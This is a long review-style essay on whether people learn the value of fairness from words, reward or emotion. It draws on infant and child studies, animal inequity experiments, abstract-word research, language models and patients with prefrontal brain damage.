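Infants' choices come closer to measuring how much fairness matters to them. *The developmental roots of fairness* (2011) reports that infants aged 12 to 18 months evaluated people by the outcomes of their sharing, as shown by how long the infants looked and which character they chose by hand. If a baby picks the fair distributor over the unfair one, she has some preference for even sharing as well as familiarity with it.

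#### Infants who share

Schmidt and Sommerville also connected the looking test to how infants shared toys. Each infant chose one of two toys, and a researcher then handed over the other. A stranger asked for one of them. Of 38 infants, twelve gave away the toy they preferred, fourteen gave away the other and twelve gave nothing.

Eleven of the twelve infants who gave up their favourite toy had looked longer at the unfair outcome, while twelve of the fourteen who gave the toy they liked less had looked longer at the fair one. The researchers infer that the generous infants were attending to fairness and the others to physical details. In the films, the distributor moved for 15 per cent longer towards the person who would get more, so an infant who noticed only the movements might expect an uneven result. The difference between the two groups could equally come from experience. A child from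 a household where people give things away may both give more herself and expect others to divide food evenly.

As a group, the infants in the sharing task showed no clear expectation of fairness, since 21 looked longer at the unfair outcome and 17 at the fair one. The claim therefore relies heavily on differences between individual infants. McMillan and colleagues warn that infant measures are often unreliable at that level, because a task that works for a group may not give the same result twice for the same child. The comparison between the two kinds of sharer included only 26 infants, so the finding needs to be repeated with a larger sample.

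*Developmental Differences in Infants' Fairness Expectations* provides some independent support for a link between sharing and expecting others to share. Around the ages when the expectation emerges, infants who had started to share in everyday life were more likely to have it. A reward theorist could say that adults smile when a baby hands over a toy, which makes sharing attractive. But giving and receiving toys also shows babies what people do, and an innate timetable could produce both the sharing and the expectation.

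### Refusing less and refusing more

Older children can show how much fairness matters to them by what they are willing to give up. In a typical experiment, a child can accept or refuse a division, but she has to give something up to refuse. Researchers distinguish disadvantageous inequity aversion, which is refusing to get less than someone else, from advantageous inequity aversion, which is refusing to get more.

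*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that children start refusing a smaller share than another child's at about four years old, and a larger share at about eight. Even adults are more averse to getting less than others than to getting more.

A child who turns down the smaller share may not be thinking about fairness. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* points out that people also reject such offers when nobody else would gain or lose, which suggests frustration at receiving less than they could have had. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Adults reject unequal offers more often when a person makes them, but they also reject many that come from a computer. Spite is another possible motive, and *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review that also discusses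 research on people, mentions evidence that it drives some of children's refusals.

Refusing to get more is better evidence of caring about fairness, because frustration and greed would both favour keeping the extra. However, its later arrival does not show that children acquire a new concept at eight. Suppose that a child enjoys each sweet she gets but dislikes each sweet of difference between her and another child by an amount p:

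V = own sweets − p × difference

She can accept a division or refuse it. If she refuses, neither child gets anything and V is 0. If the offer is one sweet for her and four for the other child, V is 1 − 3p, and she refuses when p is above 1/3. If she would get four and the other child one, V is 4 − 3p, and she refuses only when p is above 4/3, a threshold four times as high. With p at 0.5, she refuses the first offer and accepts the second, though she dislikes both inequalities equally. As with the stickers, a growing weight on evenness could explain why she starts refusing the second offer later, without any change in how she represents the two offers.

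Children can refuse the larger share at a younger age when they give up less by doing so. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) tested 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. The six- to eight-year-olds preferred to throw an item away rather than keep it and have more than another child, as in an earlier experiment, but here the five-year-olds did too. Nobody gained anything from the waste, so the children apparently either disliked the inequality itself or wanted to look fair to the adult running the test. Byrnes's account of approval would predict that they wanted to look fair.

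Reactions of this kind develop in broadly similar ways across diverse cultural groups, according to the introduction to *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality*. Children first form expectations about fairness, then share in some contexts, and by late childhood conform more generally to fairness norms. Cultures differ in when these stages appear and in whether they give more weight to equality or merit.

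The shared pattern suggests that children don't need any particular society's teaching to care about how things are divided. This concern could come from innate tendencies or from experiences common to children everywhere, such as wanting food that someone else is holding. The differences show that upbringing affects which divisions children consider fair. But by the time children refuse unequal offers, they have had years of both explanations and praise, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two.

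### Monkeys and grapes

Researchers have also looked for fairness without words in animals. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes the experiment that started this research, which Brosnan and de Waal published in 2003. Two brown capuchin monkeys sat in neighbouring cages and could each exchange a token for food. They traded when both got cucumber, but when one got a grape for the same token, the other often refused to hand over its token or rejected the cucumber. Later studies reported similar reactions in macaques, chimpanzees, cotton-top tamarins and dogs.

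The monkey may be objecting to unequal rewards, but a simpler explanation is that it has seen a grape and now expects something better than cucumber. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cucumber is worth 0.3 to the monkey and a grape 1. If it expects cucumber and gets cucumber, the reward prediction error is 0. If seeing grapes raises its expectation to 0.8, the same cucumber produces an error of −0.5. This calculation involves no comparison with the other monkey. A similar explanation may hold for dogs. *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs’ responses in inequity paradigms* suggests that their behaviour may depend on which rewards they think they can get. Researchers can test such explanations by placing the better food in view without giving it to a partner.

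Refusing the cucumber also increases the inequality, because the monkey goes without while its neighbour keeps the grape. *Inequity aversion in dogs* notes that a person who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game reduces the inequality, because the other player loses their money too. This difference rules out the idea that the monkey is trying to make the outcome more equal. Fairness could still matter, since people sometimes refuse a poor offer even in the impunity game, where the other player keeps the money anyway.

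Failed replications of inequity aversion in animals have accumulated alongside the positive reports. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, brought together the experiments in which animals could accept or reject a reward and found no evidence of it. This seriously weakens the claim that other species share our dislike of getting less than a partner, at least as this kind of task measures it.

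The result is consistent with the earlier account of how hunters might have come to share meat fairly. That account only requires individuals to resent getting less than they have come to expect, which is the remaining explanation for the monkeys' behavior. The result also gives little support to the verbal account, because animals differ from people in many ways besides lacking language. Some researchers think inequity aversion evolved in humans because they cooperate so much with non-relatives.

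### A precursor or the concept itself

An infant who reacts when one person gets three crackers and another gets one might have a precursor of justice, an ability that the adult concept later builds on. To have the concept itself, she would need to group very different situations together as unjust, including some where the shares are equal and some where there is nothing to share.

By the middle of the second year, infants consider a little more than how much each person gets. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* cites experiments in which 19-month-olds found an equal division unexpected when one person had worked harder. A simple liking for symmetry can't explain this. In other experiments, 17-month-olds expected people to favour their own group when there wasn't enough for everyone.

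The second finding shows that what people expect can be far from what they think is right. Many adults expect officials to give jobs to their relatives, and think it wrong. A toddler who expects favouritism may have learned how people behave without any view about how they should. The same could be true of her expectation of equal shares. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* reports that ten-month-olds expect others not to approach someone who has shared unfairly. This is better evidence that infants evaluate behaviour, but they could still be only predicting who avoids whom.

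Babies also seem to have difficulty separating a person's character from a single act. In Woo and colleagues' second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never varied. The 48 infants looked somewhat longer at the more helpful rabbit by one measure, but other analyses found no reliable preference, and only 27 infants looked longer at it. The infants didn't seem to notice the change. A third experiment, in which the odd act came first, found no preference. An adult who thinks a judge is fair can keep that opinion after one bad ruling and still call the ruling unfair, but there is no sign that infants can separate the two judgements in this way.

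Some researchers describe infants' early abilities in richer terms. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* discusses the idea that unfairness is bad more because it denies someone the respect they deserve than because they lose goods. If infants understood unfairness that way, they would grasp much of what makes a small slice of cake and a rigged trial both unfair. But in most of the experiments, babies watch a person, a puppet or a shape with eyes hand out things like strawberries or coloured discs, and they could react to the uneven numbers without any idea of respect. Even for older children, *No Fair!* treats it as an open question whether they see an unfair distribution as a moral wrong, like hitting someone, or as a lesser breach of the rules, like wearing pyjamas to school.

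The infant studies therefore count against the claim that words supply everything in a concept of justice. They leave open whether people rely mainly on words to extend the concept from sharing crackers to judging court cases, because nobody has tested babies on the situations that make justice abstract. The studies also give little support to the strong reward account. If concern for fairness began with an infant's own losses, it should appear first where she has something to lose, but in most of these experiments she has no stake in who gets the crackers. Children start refusing a smaller share years later, though babies can't easily play the games that measure this.

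### Adults without language

Someone who grew up without language would be a more direct test, because the early reaction would have had years to develop. Some deaf people grow up among hearing relatives who don't sign, and reach adulthood with only the gestures they have worked out at home. They have seen people share, quarrel, punish and forgive, and others have approved of them and been angry with them. If such an adult protested when someone punished the wrong person, or thought that whoever did the work should get more, then a person could have much of the value of justice without a word for it.

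Researchers seem to have rarely tested moral values in people without a full language. They have more often studied whether these people can reason about exact numbers or understand that someone else holds a false belief. To study justice, researchers could use acted scenes or pictures and ask participants to divide rewards or choose between two people who distribute them. A negative result would be difficult to interpret, because a child who has no shared language also misses schooling, stories and much of ordinary company, so she has fewer chances to learn about justice by any route.

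Adults who lose language through a stroke, a condition called aphasia, can show whether a value persists without the word for it, though not where it came from, because they learned their values while they could still speak. If a woman with severe aphasia no longer understands the word "unfair" but still objects to an unfair division, her value can't exist only as a word tied to other words. Here too, researchers have concentrated on abilities such as arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Patients who keep those abilities may also keep their sense of justice, but working out what another person believes is not the same as caring whether someone has cheated him.

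## Whether words alone can teach what a value is

Researchers have seldom studied how people without language understand justice. They know more about the opposite case, where learners have the words but lack some of the experience that usually goes with them. People born blind learn about colour this way, and language models learn almost everything this way. Evidence from children is harder to interpret because they hear about unfairness and experience it in the same years.

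Most of the research on children is about abstract words in general, few of which name values. But a child who couldn't learn "idea" or "promise" from talk probably wouldn't learn "justice" that way either.

### Help from other people

A toddler can learn "dog" with little help, because dogs look alike and are often present when somebody says the word. Fini and Borghi (2019), in *Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning*, argue that she depends much more on other people for abstract concepts, which have no visible boundary. Borghi's theory, "words as social tools", holds that social experience matters most for abstract words because, as *Abstract concepts and simulated competition* explains, their meanings are open and speakers often have to negotiate them. When two sisters argue over whether the elder should get the larger bedroom, they are partly arguing about what "fair" means.

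The philosopher Guy Dove also thinks that abstract concepts rely on language more than concrete ones do. According to *The body and the fading away of abstract concepts and words*, he stresses that language is a means of thinking as well as of communicating. Borghi, Mazzuca and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Words as Social Tools*, say that both Dove and Borghi recognise a crucial role for the senses and movement, and Borghi adds people's awareness of their own bodies and thoughts. The two theories therefore support a moderate version of the verbal account, in which people learn what a concept like justice covers mainly, but not only, through talk.

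*Abstract concepts*, a review, reports that chewing gum interferes more with thinking about abstract concepts than about concrete ones, perhaps because people silently talk to themselves about the abstract ones. The review also notes that results are inconsistent for shallow tasks, and that nobody has established whether people need the mouth to understand the meaning. These findings are mostly about how people use concepts they already have. An adult might silently repeat the word "justice" even if she first learned what it means by being cheated.

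### Emotion as a starting point

Gabriella Vigliocco and her colleagues think that emotion also helps children learn abstract words. In their theory, people understand every word through a mixture of experience and language. The experience behind "pen" is mostly seeing and handling pens, while feelings play a larger part for abstract words. *Using affective knowledge to generate and validate a set of emotion-related, action words* applies this to "justice", which evokes the joy, frustration or dismay people feel at a jury's verdict. This resembles Sotala's proposal that emotions determine which situations people treat as alike.

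The best-known evidence is about how quickly adults recognise words. They usually recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones. Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011), in *The representation of abstract words*, matched 40 abstract words with 40 concrete ones for how easily people could picture them, how familiar they were and ten other properties. Fifty-eight English speakers then told the words from invented ones. They recognised the abstract words faster, in 568 milliseconds against 590 for the concrete ones.

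Emotion seems to explain the advantage of abstract words, which disappeared when the researchers used 774 words with little emotional charge. A third experiment used words from across the emotional range. Valence, or how positive or negative a word is, predicted how fast people responded, and abstractness made no reliable difference once the analysis accounted for valence.

However, we can learn little about what a word means from an advantage of 22 milliseconds. A reader may recognise "justice" quickly because it is emotionally charged, but the charge doesn't help her distinguish justice from mercy or loyalty, which also feel good. This charge resembles V, the final judgment, in the formula V(x) = w · f(x), and very different representations can produce the same V. Feelings also depend on which side a person is on. The winner and loser of a lawsuit react in opposite ways to the same verdict,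 and football supporters feel much the same joy and dismay over a penalty. A child with only these feelings to learn from would struggle to work out what a verdict has in common with sharing stickers.

The link between emotion and abstractness is also less regular than the theory suggests. *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words* compares three sets of ratings. One shows a weak link, another shows none, and in the third both positive and negative words tend to be more abstract than neutral ones. Brain recordings are similarly mixed. *Differential Impact of Emotion on Semantic Processing of Abstract and Concrete Words* describes two studies in which emotion affected the response to concrete words only. But *Fine‐Grained Concreteness Effects on Word Processing and Representation Across Three Tasks* found a stronger response to abstract words when people attended to their emotional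 content.

#### When children learn abstract words

Emotion might still help children start learning abstract words, even if it can't supply the whole meaning. In *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence*, Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco analysed adults' estimates of when they had learned each of about 13,000 English words. On these estimates, abstract words make up less than 10 per cent of a child's vocabulary before the age of four and more than 40 per cent by twelve, and the share rises fastest at about eight and a half. People learn both positive and negative abstract words earlier than neutral ones, whereas among concrete words only the positive ones come early.

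Adults can't reliably remember when they learned a word, although their estimates follow how often the word occurs on children's television. Ponari and her colleagues therefore also asked children to tell real words from invented ones. Eight- and nine-year-olds recognised positive abstract words better than neutral ones, but the analysis included only 16 children in that age group. The researchers found no such advantage at ages six to seven or ten to eleven, and no reliable advantage for negative words at any age. The youngest children may have known too few of the words.

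In *The role of emotional valence in learning novel abstract concepts* (2020), the same team then taught children new abstract words. *Learning Abstract Concepts*, the project report by Vigliocco, Norbury and Ponari (2017), describes four days of stories and games, with 20 minutes of teaching a day. Children in the third and fourth years of school later gave better definitions of emotional words, such as "karma", than of neutral ones, such as "analogy". Fifth-year children showed no difference. In *Learning and Processing Abstract Words and Concepts*, Vigliocco, Ponari and Norbury (2018) compare learning through emotion with learning from the way words occur together. Children may rely more on the second as their language improves.

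Using emotional language in the lessons made no difference. This is hard for the theory to explain, since emotional lessons should help if feeling connects a word to its meaning. But the lessons meant to be neutral also contained many emotional words, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of emotional language.

### Whether the feeling comes from the words

People could feel something about justice because of what has happened to them, or because of the company the word keeps. Lenci, Lebani and Passaro (2018), in *The Emotions of Abstract Words*, explored the second possibility with a program that had no feelings and learned only from Italian text. It recorded which words occurred within a few words of each other and scored each pair by how far this exceeded chance:

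score(x, y) = max(0, log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))])

Suppose that "injustice" appears in one passage in 1,000 and "anger" in one in 500. By chance, both would appear in one passage in 500,000. If they actually appear together in one in 62,500, that is eight times the chance rate, and the score is log₂ 8 = 3.

The program built a representation of each word from these scores. Lenci and his colleagues compared 417 nouns with words that people strongly associate with emotions such as joy and anger. On average, the abstract nouns were closer to the emotion words than the concrete nouns were, and they tended to occur among other emotional words. The researchers conclude that the emotional content of abstract words might be a by-product of how people use them.

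This fits Millidge's claim that a value concept at first gets its valence from the concepts around it. But people had to tell the program which words go with joy or anger. Talk can connect "injustice" with the feeling of anger only if "anger" already means something to the listener, and she presumably learned that partly by being angry. The causation could also run the other way, since people may write about injustice and anger together because injustice made them angry.

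In *How do children learn new words via reading emotional narratives?*, Dong, Mak and colleagues (2025) tested how much feeling children pick up from reading. They had 118 children aged seven to eleven read an alien's diary, written in English with some invented adjectives. Each adjective appeared in two short entries that were both pleasant, both unpleasant or both neutral. In one entry, the alien had a "lenful" argument with a classmate. The children later recognised 75 per cent of the adjectives from unpleasant entries, 73 per cent of those from pleasant entries and 67 per cent of those from neutral entries.

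When asked whether each adjective meant something good, bad or neutral, the children were right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They did much better with the diary entries in front of them, suggesting English translations that matched the mood, with an average rating of 7.31 out of 9 for pleasant entries and 3.27 for unpleasant ones. They could work out the feeling from the text, but after two readings they had barely learned to associate that feeling with the word. They will hear "unfair" far more than twice, so a much stronger association could form over the years.

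### Children with a language disorder

If children learn abstract words mainly from language, those who have trouble with language should be especially poor at them. Vigliocco, Ponari and Norbury tested this in *The Role of Linguistic Information in Learning Abstract Words* (2017) with 18 English children aged 8 to 13 who had developmental language disorder. Children with this condition have, for no obvious reason, much weaker language than others their age. The researchers compared them with 18 children of the same age and 18 younger children with similar vocabularies.

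The children explained words to a cartoon alien, and two researchers who did not know their diagnoses scored the explanations from 0 to 4. Children with the disorder averaged 0.80, while others of their age averaged 1.63. Those with the disorder did worse on both abstract and concrete words, with no reliable sign of extra difficulty with the abstract ones. The same pattern appeared when the children had to tell real words from invented ones, except in one child, who recognised 79 per cent of the concrete words and 42 per cent of the abstract ones. The journal version, *Learning Abstract Words and Concepts* (2018), concludes that language helps with every kind of word but does not have a primary role in learning abstract ones.

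That conclusion is stronger than the results allow, because such low scores can hide a special difficulty with abstract words. Suppose that typical children average 2.0 on concrete words and 1.2 on abstract words, while children with the disorder average 1.0 and 0.3. The disorder has reduced their concrete score by half and their abstract score by three quarters. But the gap between the two scores is 0.8 for typical children and 0.7 for children with the disorder, so a test that compares the gaps would not detect a special problem with abstract words.

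These children also hear ordinary conversation all day. Their most severe difficulties are with grammar, and they may still be fairly good at noticing which words go together. The study is good evidence that children can learn some abstract words without normal language skills, but weaker evidence against the idea that they get most of the meaning from talk.

Results differ in other groups. *Learning and Using Abstract Words* (Lorusso, Burigo and colleagues, 2017) compared stories told by people with Down syndrome, who have particular difficulty with language, and people with Williams syndrome, who have more difficulty with space and vision. As predicted, those with Down syndrome used a higher proportion of concrete words. But the two conditions differ in many other ways, and a person may understand words that she doesn't use in a story. *Processing Sentences with Literal versus Figurative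 Use of Verbs* reports brain responses suggesting that children with a language impairment do find abstract words harder to process.

Vigliocco's group also tested 34 autistic boys. Autism often makes social understanding harder, so if children learned abstract words mainly through social or emotional understanding, autistic children should find them especially difficult. The boys with otherwise normal language did as well as their peers, and those who also had a language impairment did worse on abstract and concrete words alike. This counts against Borghi's emphasis on social experience, and to some extent against Vigliocco's own emphasis on emotion, for the same reason that the first study counts against language. But children may have several ways of learning these words and use whichever works best for them. If so, weakening one of them would not show how much other children rely on it.

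### The first value words

Children begin to understand some abstract words very early. The review *Abstract concepts* describes an experiment in which parents named events shown on video. Babies looked at the right event by ten months and did markedly better at fourteen. Bellagamba, Borghi and colleagues (2022) studied speech in *Abstractness emerges progressively over the second year of life*. They filmed eight children every two weeks, from 12 to 24 months of age, as they played with their mothers. The children gradually used more words for abstract concepts, with large increases between 12 and 15 months and between 22 and 24 months.

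According to Vigliocco's project report, "good", "bad" and "naughty" are among the first abstract words children learn, and children know them by about age four. The report relies on adults' estimates, which indicate roughly when children learn the words but not how they use them. A two-year-old may call a biscuit good because she likes it and a dog good because her mother just called it that.

Recorded speech to children is mostly positive. Ponari and her colleagues had ratings for 162 abstract words from a large collection of such speech, and 89 of the words were positive and 25 negative. Among the 50 most frequent words in their sample, abstract or concrete, more than half were positive and none were negative. Children hear some of these words as praise, as in "good girl", so the counts can't show whether children learn from the words or from the reward.

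None of these counts tracks "fair", and a count alone would not show when children understand the word. A child who shouts "That's not fair!" whenever she loses may mean only that she wanted to win. It would be better evidence if she said that something was unfair to somebody else, or admitted that her own larger slice was unfair. Transcripts that record who had what could show how much later children begin to use the word in these ways. If a child first used it only for her own losses and gradually extended it to other people, this would suggest that she started from a bad feeling. If she used it correctly for strangers from the start, she probably learned a rule from what people said.

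Babies seem to expect even shares well before they can say "fair", so a child may first learn the word as a name for something she has already noticed. Words would then matter most for the parts of fairness she can't see, such as why judges should not hear their own brothers' cases.

### Colour without sight

A person blind from birth can still learn from other people that ripe tomatoes and blood are both red, and that orange is closer to red than to blue. That last fact is about how a set of concepts relate to each other, which is what the verbal account says children learn about values. A child could likewise learn from other people that a bribe is closer to cheating than to a birthday present.

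*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people judged the similarity of colour words in a brain scanner. A brain region responds less strongly when it has just dealt with something similar, so a region that responds less to "orange" after "red" than to "blue" after "red" is probably representing which colours are alike. The researchers found this pattern in an area of the visual cortex in sighted people, and in regions of the temporal lobe involved in language in blind people.

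Alternatively, blind people may translate colours into their other senses. The philosopher John Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The scans are some evidence against this, because the pattern appeared in regions linked to language. But the upper part of the temporal lobe also handles hearing, so location alone can't completely rule out that blind people translate colours into sounds.

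The experiment suggests that the brain can keep the same kind of knowledge in two forms, one based on sight and one on language. Sighted people hear as much talk about colour as blind people do, so they may well have both forms, although a difference between two groups doesn't prove that one person has both. The visual form doesn't seem to need words in every species, since Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) found in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that macaques, which have no developed language system, also represent the colours of familiar objects. In people the two forms may be less independent. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* argues that such knowledge in the visual cortex requires a connection with the language system.

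A value could also have two forms. Write f₁ for a representation learned from talk and f₂ for one formed by experience, each with its own weights:

V(x) = w₁ · f₁(x) + w₂ · f₂(x)

Suppose a woman grew up hearing that haggling is a fair way to settle a price, but traders have often humiliated her. What she heard might add 0.5 to her judgment of a new sale and her experience might subtract 0.7, for a total of −0.2. She could then sincerely explain why haggling is fair and still feel wronged by it. Researchers who only asked her to define the word would learn about f₁, the contribution of what she heard, but not about f₂, the contribution of her experience.

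The comparison with colour has an important limit, because blind people learn about red from people who can see it, but nobody can see justice. On the verbal account, everyone is in the blind person's position and can learn only from what other people say. Someone who thinks that values start from reward or emotion would say that we are more like sighted people, because nearly everyone has been cheated and knows what it is like. The experiment can't decide between these accounts, but it makes the verbal one more plausible, since it suggests that people can learn how a set of concepts fits together from talk, without the experience those concepts describe.

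### What language models can show

A blind person has been praised and cheated like anyone else, so she has much experience that bears on values. A language model trained only on text has no such experience, because it has never been hungry, had friends or had anything taken from it. If it can still distinguish fair from unfair, the information must be in the text.

The older program that Lenci and his colleagues used could place a word among the emotions but could not judge a situation. Dong and her colleagues had a later model, BERT, rate the mood of the alien's diary entries. Like 19 adult readers, it rated the pleasant entries highest and the unpleasant ones lowest. Current chatbots can do much more. If asked whether a referee may accept free holidays from a team's owner, they usually give a sensible answer with reasons. Millidge expected models trained on human writing to form humanlike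 value concepts, and this seems correct for ordinary cases like the referee's.

It is harder to say how closely their judgments match ours, because a single measure of agreement can be misleading. Suppose people rate six acts from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good) and give them −4, −4, −1, 1, 4 and 4. A model gives −4, −4, 1, −1, 4 and 4. The correlation between the ratings is 62/66, or about 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Yet the model has reversed the ratings of the only two acts that people find difficult. A good test should report such cases separately and use new ones, since a model may have been trained on published tests and their answers. It should also specify whose judgments the model is supposed to match, because people disagree about many of the hard cases.

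#### Text and later training

A chatbot's answers also reflect more than text. After a model has learned to predict writing, developers usually train it further with rewards, for example by having people or other models rate its answers. In a common form of this training, the developers penalise the model for moving too far from what it learned from text. The ideal result is then:

P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × e^(r/β)

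Here r is the reward for an answer and β sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the model. Suppose a model is asked about a landlord who keeps a deposit for no reason. After training on text alone, it answers "unfair" with probability 0.6 and "fair" with probability 0.4. If the raters' preference for "unfair" is worth a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the odds of "unfair" are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.92. If the probability had started at 0.2, the same reward training would have raised it to 0.65.

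In this ideal case, text supplies the possible answers and their initial odds, and reward changes the odds. This seems to match the roles that the verbal account gives to text and reward. But the equation describes only the model's answers, and training could also alter the representations that produce them. Longer or stronger training can move a model much further from its starting point.

A fair test of what text can teach therefore has to use the model before this later training. Such a model will continue a gangster's speech as readily as a judge's, so researchers can't just ask for its opinion. They can check whether it gives "unfair" a higher probability than "fair" at the end of a story about a rigged contest, and then whether later training changes how it ranks different cases or only how strongly it answers. Even this test doesn't entirely exclude the influence of such training,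 because recent collections of online writing include the output of earlier chatbots.

#### From models to children

A model's success would show that human writing contains enough information to learn what people call fair, but not that children learn it from talk. Children also see the events the words describe, such as quarrels over biscuits, while the model has only the text. Reward may also have shaped that text, because its writers had been praised, cheated and punished.

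Children also learn from far fewer words than large language models, which now train on trillions. A child who hears 10 million words a year, a generous estimate, has heard 40 million by her fourth birthday. If people use "fair" in its moral sense once in every 50,000 words, she has heard it used that way about 800 times by then, while a training set of 10 trillion words contains about 200 million such uses.

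By then, many children can say that they ought to share equally. Either they learn much more from each word than current models do, or they get help from other sources, such as what they see, feel or were born expecting. They also hear many of the words while seeing a case the words apply to, as when a father says "that's not fair" as one child grabs both swings.

Researchers can reduce the difference between models and children by training a model only on the amount and kind of speech a young child hears. If the model could then tell fair divisions from unfair ones in new stories, the claim that children hear too few words would no longer be a good objection to the verbal account. If it failed, it might lack the sight of the swings or the feeling of being left without one, or it might need a better way of learning from the same sentences.

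## Whether knowing a value and caring about it can come apart

Most adults who know what justice is also care about it, so in ordinary life it is hard to tell whether knowing and caring depend on the same brain systems. Studying people with brain damage can help, because damage sometimes removes one ability and spares another that normally accompanies it. If one kind of damage took away a person's concern for justice but not their understanding of it, and another kind did the reverse, then knowing and caring would rely on at least partly separate systems in the adult brain.

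Finding people who can explain a norm but no longer live by it would not be enough to show that the two abilities use separate systems. Suppose that explaining a norm takes 30 per cent of some general mental capacity and living by it takes 80 per cent. An injury that halved a person's capacity would leave her able to explain the norm but not to live by it, even though both abilities use the same system. The reverse case, in which someone still tries to be fair but has lost the idea of fairness, would rule out this explanation.

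Even if adults could clearly know a value without caring about it, that would be weak evidence about how they learned it. A man who learned to read music by playing the piano can still read it after losing the use of his hands, but a child who never had the use of her hands could not have learned that way. We therefore also need to know what happens when the damage occurs in childhood.

### A man who could still state the rules

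Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe a patient known as EVR, who was prudent, happily married and successful in his profession before his illness. At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that helps link situations to reward. He then went through two divorces and a series of disastrous business ventures that ended in bankruptcy. Eight years later he still could not meet his responsibilities. Because his measured intelligence was superior, people thought he was faking his difficulties.

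EVR still knew how people ought to behave. When researchers described social situations to him in the laboratory, he could state the relevant norms and work out sensible solutions.

His doctors suggested that he had lost the feelings that normally guide how people use such knowledge. On this theory, thinking about an option brings back, in most people, a trace of the bodily state that went with reward or punishment in similar situations. A man considering a doubtful business partner might feel uneasy because an earlier one cheated him. EVR could list the reasons against the partner but would feel no unease. In the formula V(x) = w · f(x), his representation of the deal, f, would be intact, but the weights w would have little effect on what he did.

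A card game gives the theory some support. Players draw cards from four decks, two that pay $100 a card and two that pay $50. The high-paying decks also carry larger losses, so a player loses $250 overall for every ten cards drawn from them and gains $250 for every ten drawn from the low-paying decks. Healthy players come to prefer the low-paying decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before drawing from a high-paying one. Adults with ventromedial damage keep choosing the high-paying decks and don't show this reaction.

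EVR is a weaker example of knowing about justice without caring about it than he first appears, because his decisions mostly harmed himself, which Greene and Haidt (2002) say is typical of such patients. The Iowa researchers who studied him reported that the more than 25 adults they had seen with prefrontal damage generally did not steal or attack people. *The neurobiology of moral sense* does describe indifference to broken moral rules, and little empathy for the victims, after damage to this region. But someone who feels less about injustice than he used to and still doesn't rob anyone has kept part of the value, if only as a habit.

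According to Schneider and Koenigs, the damage affects not only feeling but also the ability to imagine the future, recognise emotions and remember accurately. EVR may have made bad deals partly because he could not picture how they would end.

### Moral dilemmas after adult damage

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 short scenarios to six people who had suffered ventromedial prefrontal damage as adults, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and twelve healthy people. All six ventromedial patients had abnormally weak bodily reactions to emotional pictures. A psychologist judged that five of the six had a severely impaired capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life.

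The patients answered normally in most cases. All of them refused in the eight easiest personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed from healthy participants on thirteen harder ones, such as smothering one's own baby to save other people. Their odds of saying yes to these were 4.7 times those of healthy participants. If a healthy participant had a 40 per cent chance of saying yes, a patient's chance would be about 76 per cent.

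Koenigs and colleagues think that the patients still knew two explicit norms, one against harming people and one in favour of maximising overall welfare. Both norms count against abandoning the baby. In the harder scenarios the norms conflict, and most people's horror at harming someone helps to stop them from choosing to do it. The patients felt little horror and so tended to choose the option that saved more lives.

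This suggests that people store a moral value partly as rules and partly as feeling, and that the rules can survive without the feeling. However, the questions took the form "Would you…?", so people were predicting their own behaviour, not judging what was right. Young (2010) had nine patients with damage acquired in adulthood judge plainer wrongs, such as attempted murder. The patients had trouble taking intentions into account. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on these patients, notes that they judge mainly by outcomes, which distorts their view of both failed attempts and accidents. For example, they might find little wrong with a man who put sugar in his rival's coffee believing it was poison.

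Someone who excuses a failed poisoning after brain damage in adulthood has lost part of the concept of wrongdoing, or at least the ability to apply it. So the damage can impair some moral understanding as well as feeling.

Ventromedial damage can even make people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than usual. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to the patients' poorly controlled frustration when they are the victims. The patients' concern for other people is weaker than normal. A researcher who saw only the game might conclude that they care about fairness more than most people do.

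### Damage before a child learns the rules

In 1999 the Iowa researchers described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. A vehicle had run over one of them at 15 months, and she seemed to recover within days. At age three, she hardly responded to scolding or punishment, and by fourteen she needed residential treatment. She stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and never expressed guilt. The other patient had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. As an adult he ran up large debts, stole and sometimes assaulted people, also without remorse. Both had college-educated parents who gave them a lot of time, and siblings who behaved normally.

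Unlike EVR, these patients did badly when researchers asked them about right and wrong. In a standard interview, they had to say what a man should do, and why, if he can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. They reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They also thought of few solutions to everyday conflicts, such as two people wanting to watch different television channels. Yet their general knowledge, verbal reasoning, memory and reading were normal.

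This is hard to explain on the verbal account. Two people who had learned so much else from talk, and had received plenty of instruction, should also have been able to learn what justice is. The researchers thought the childhood injuries might have disrupted the brain's control of reward and punishment, and therefore the learning of anything that depends on both.

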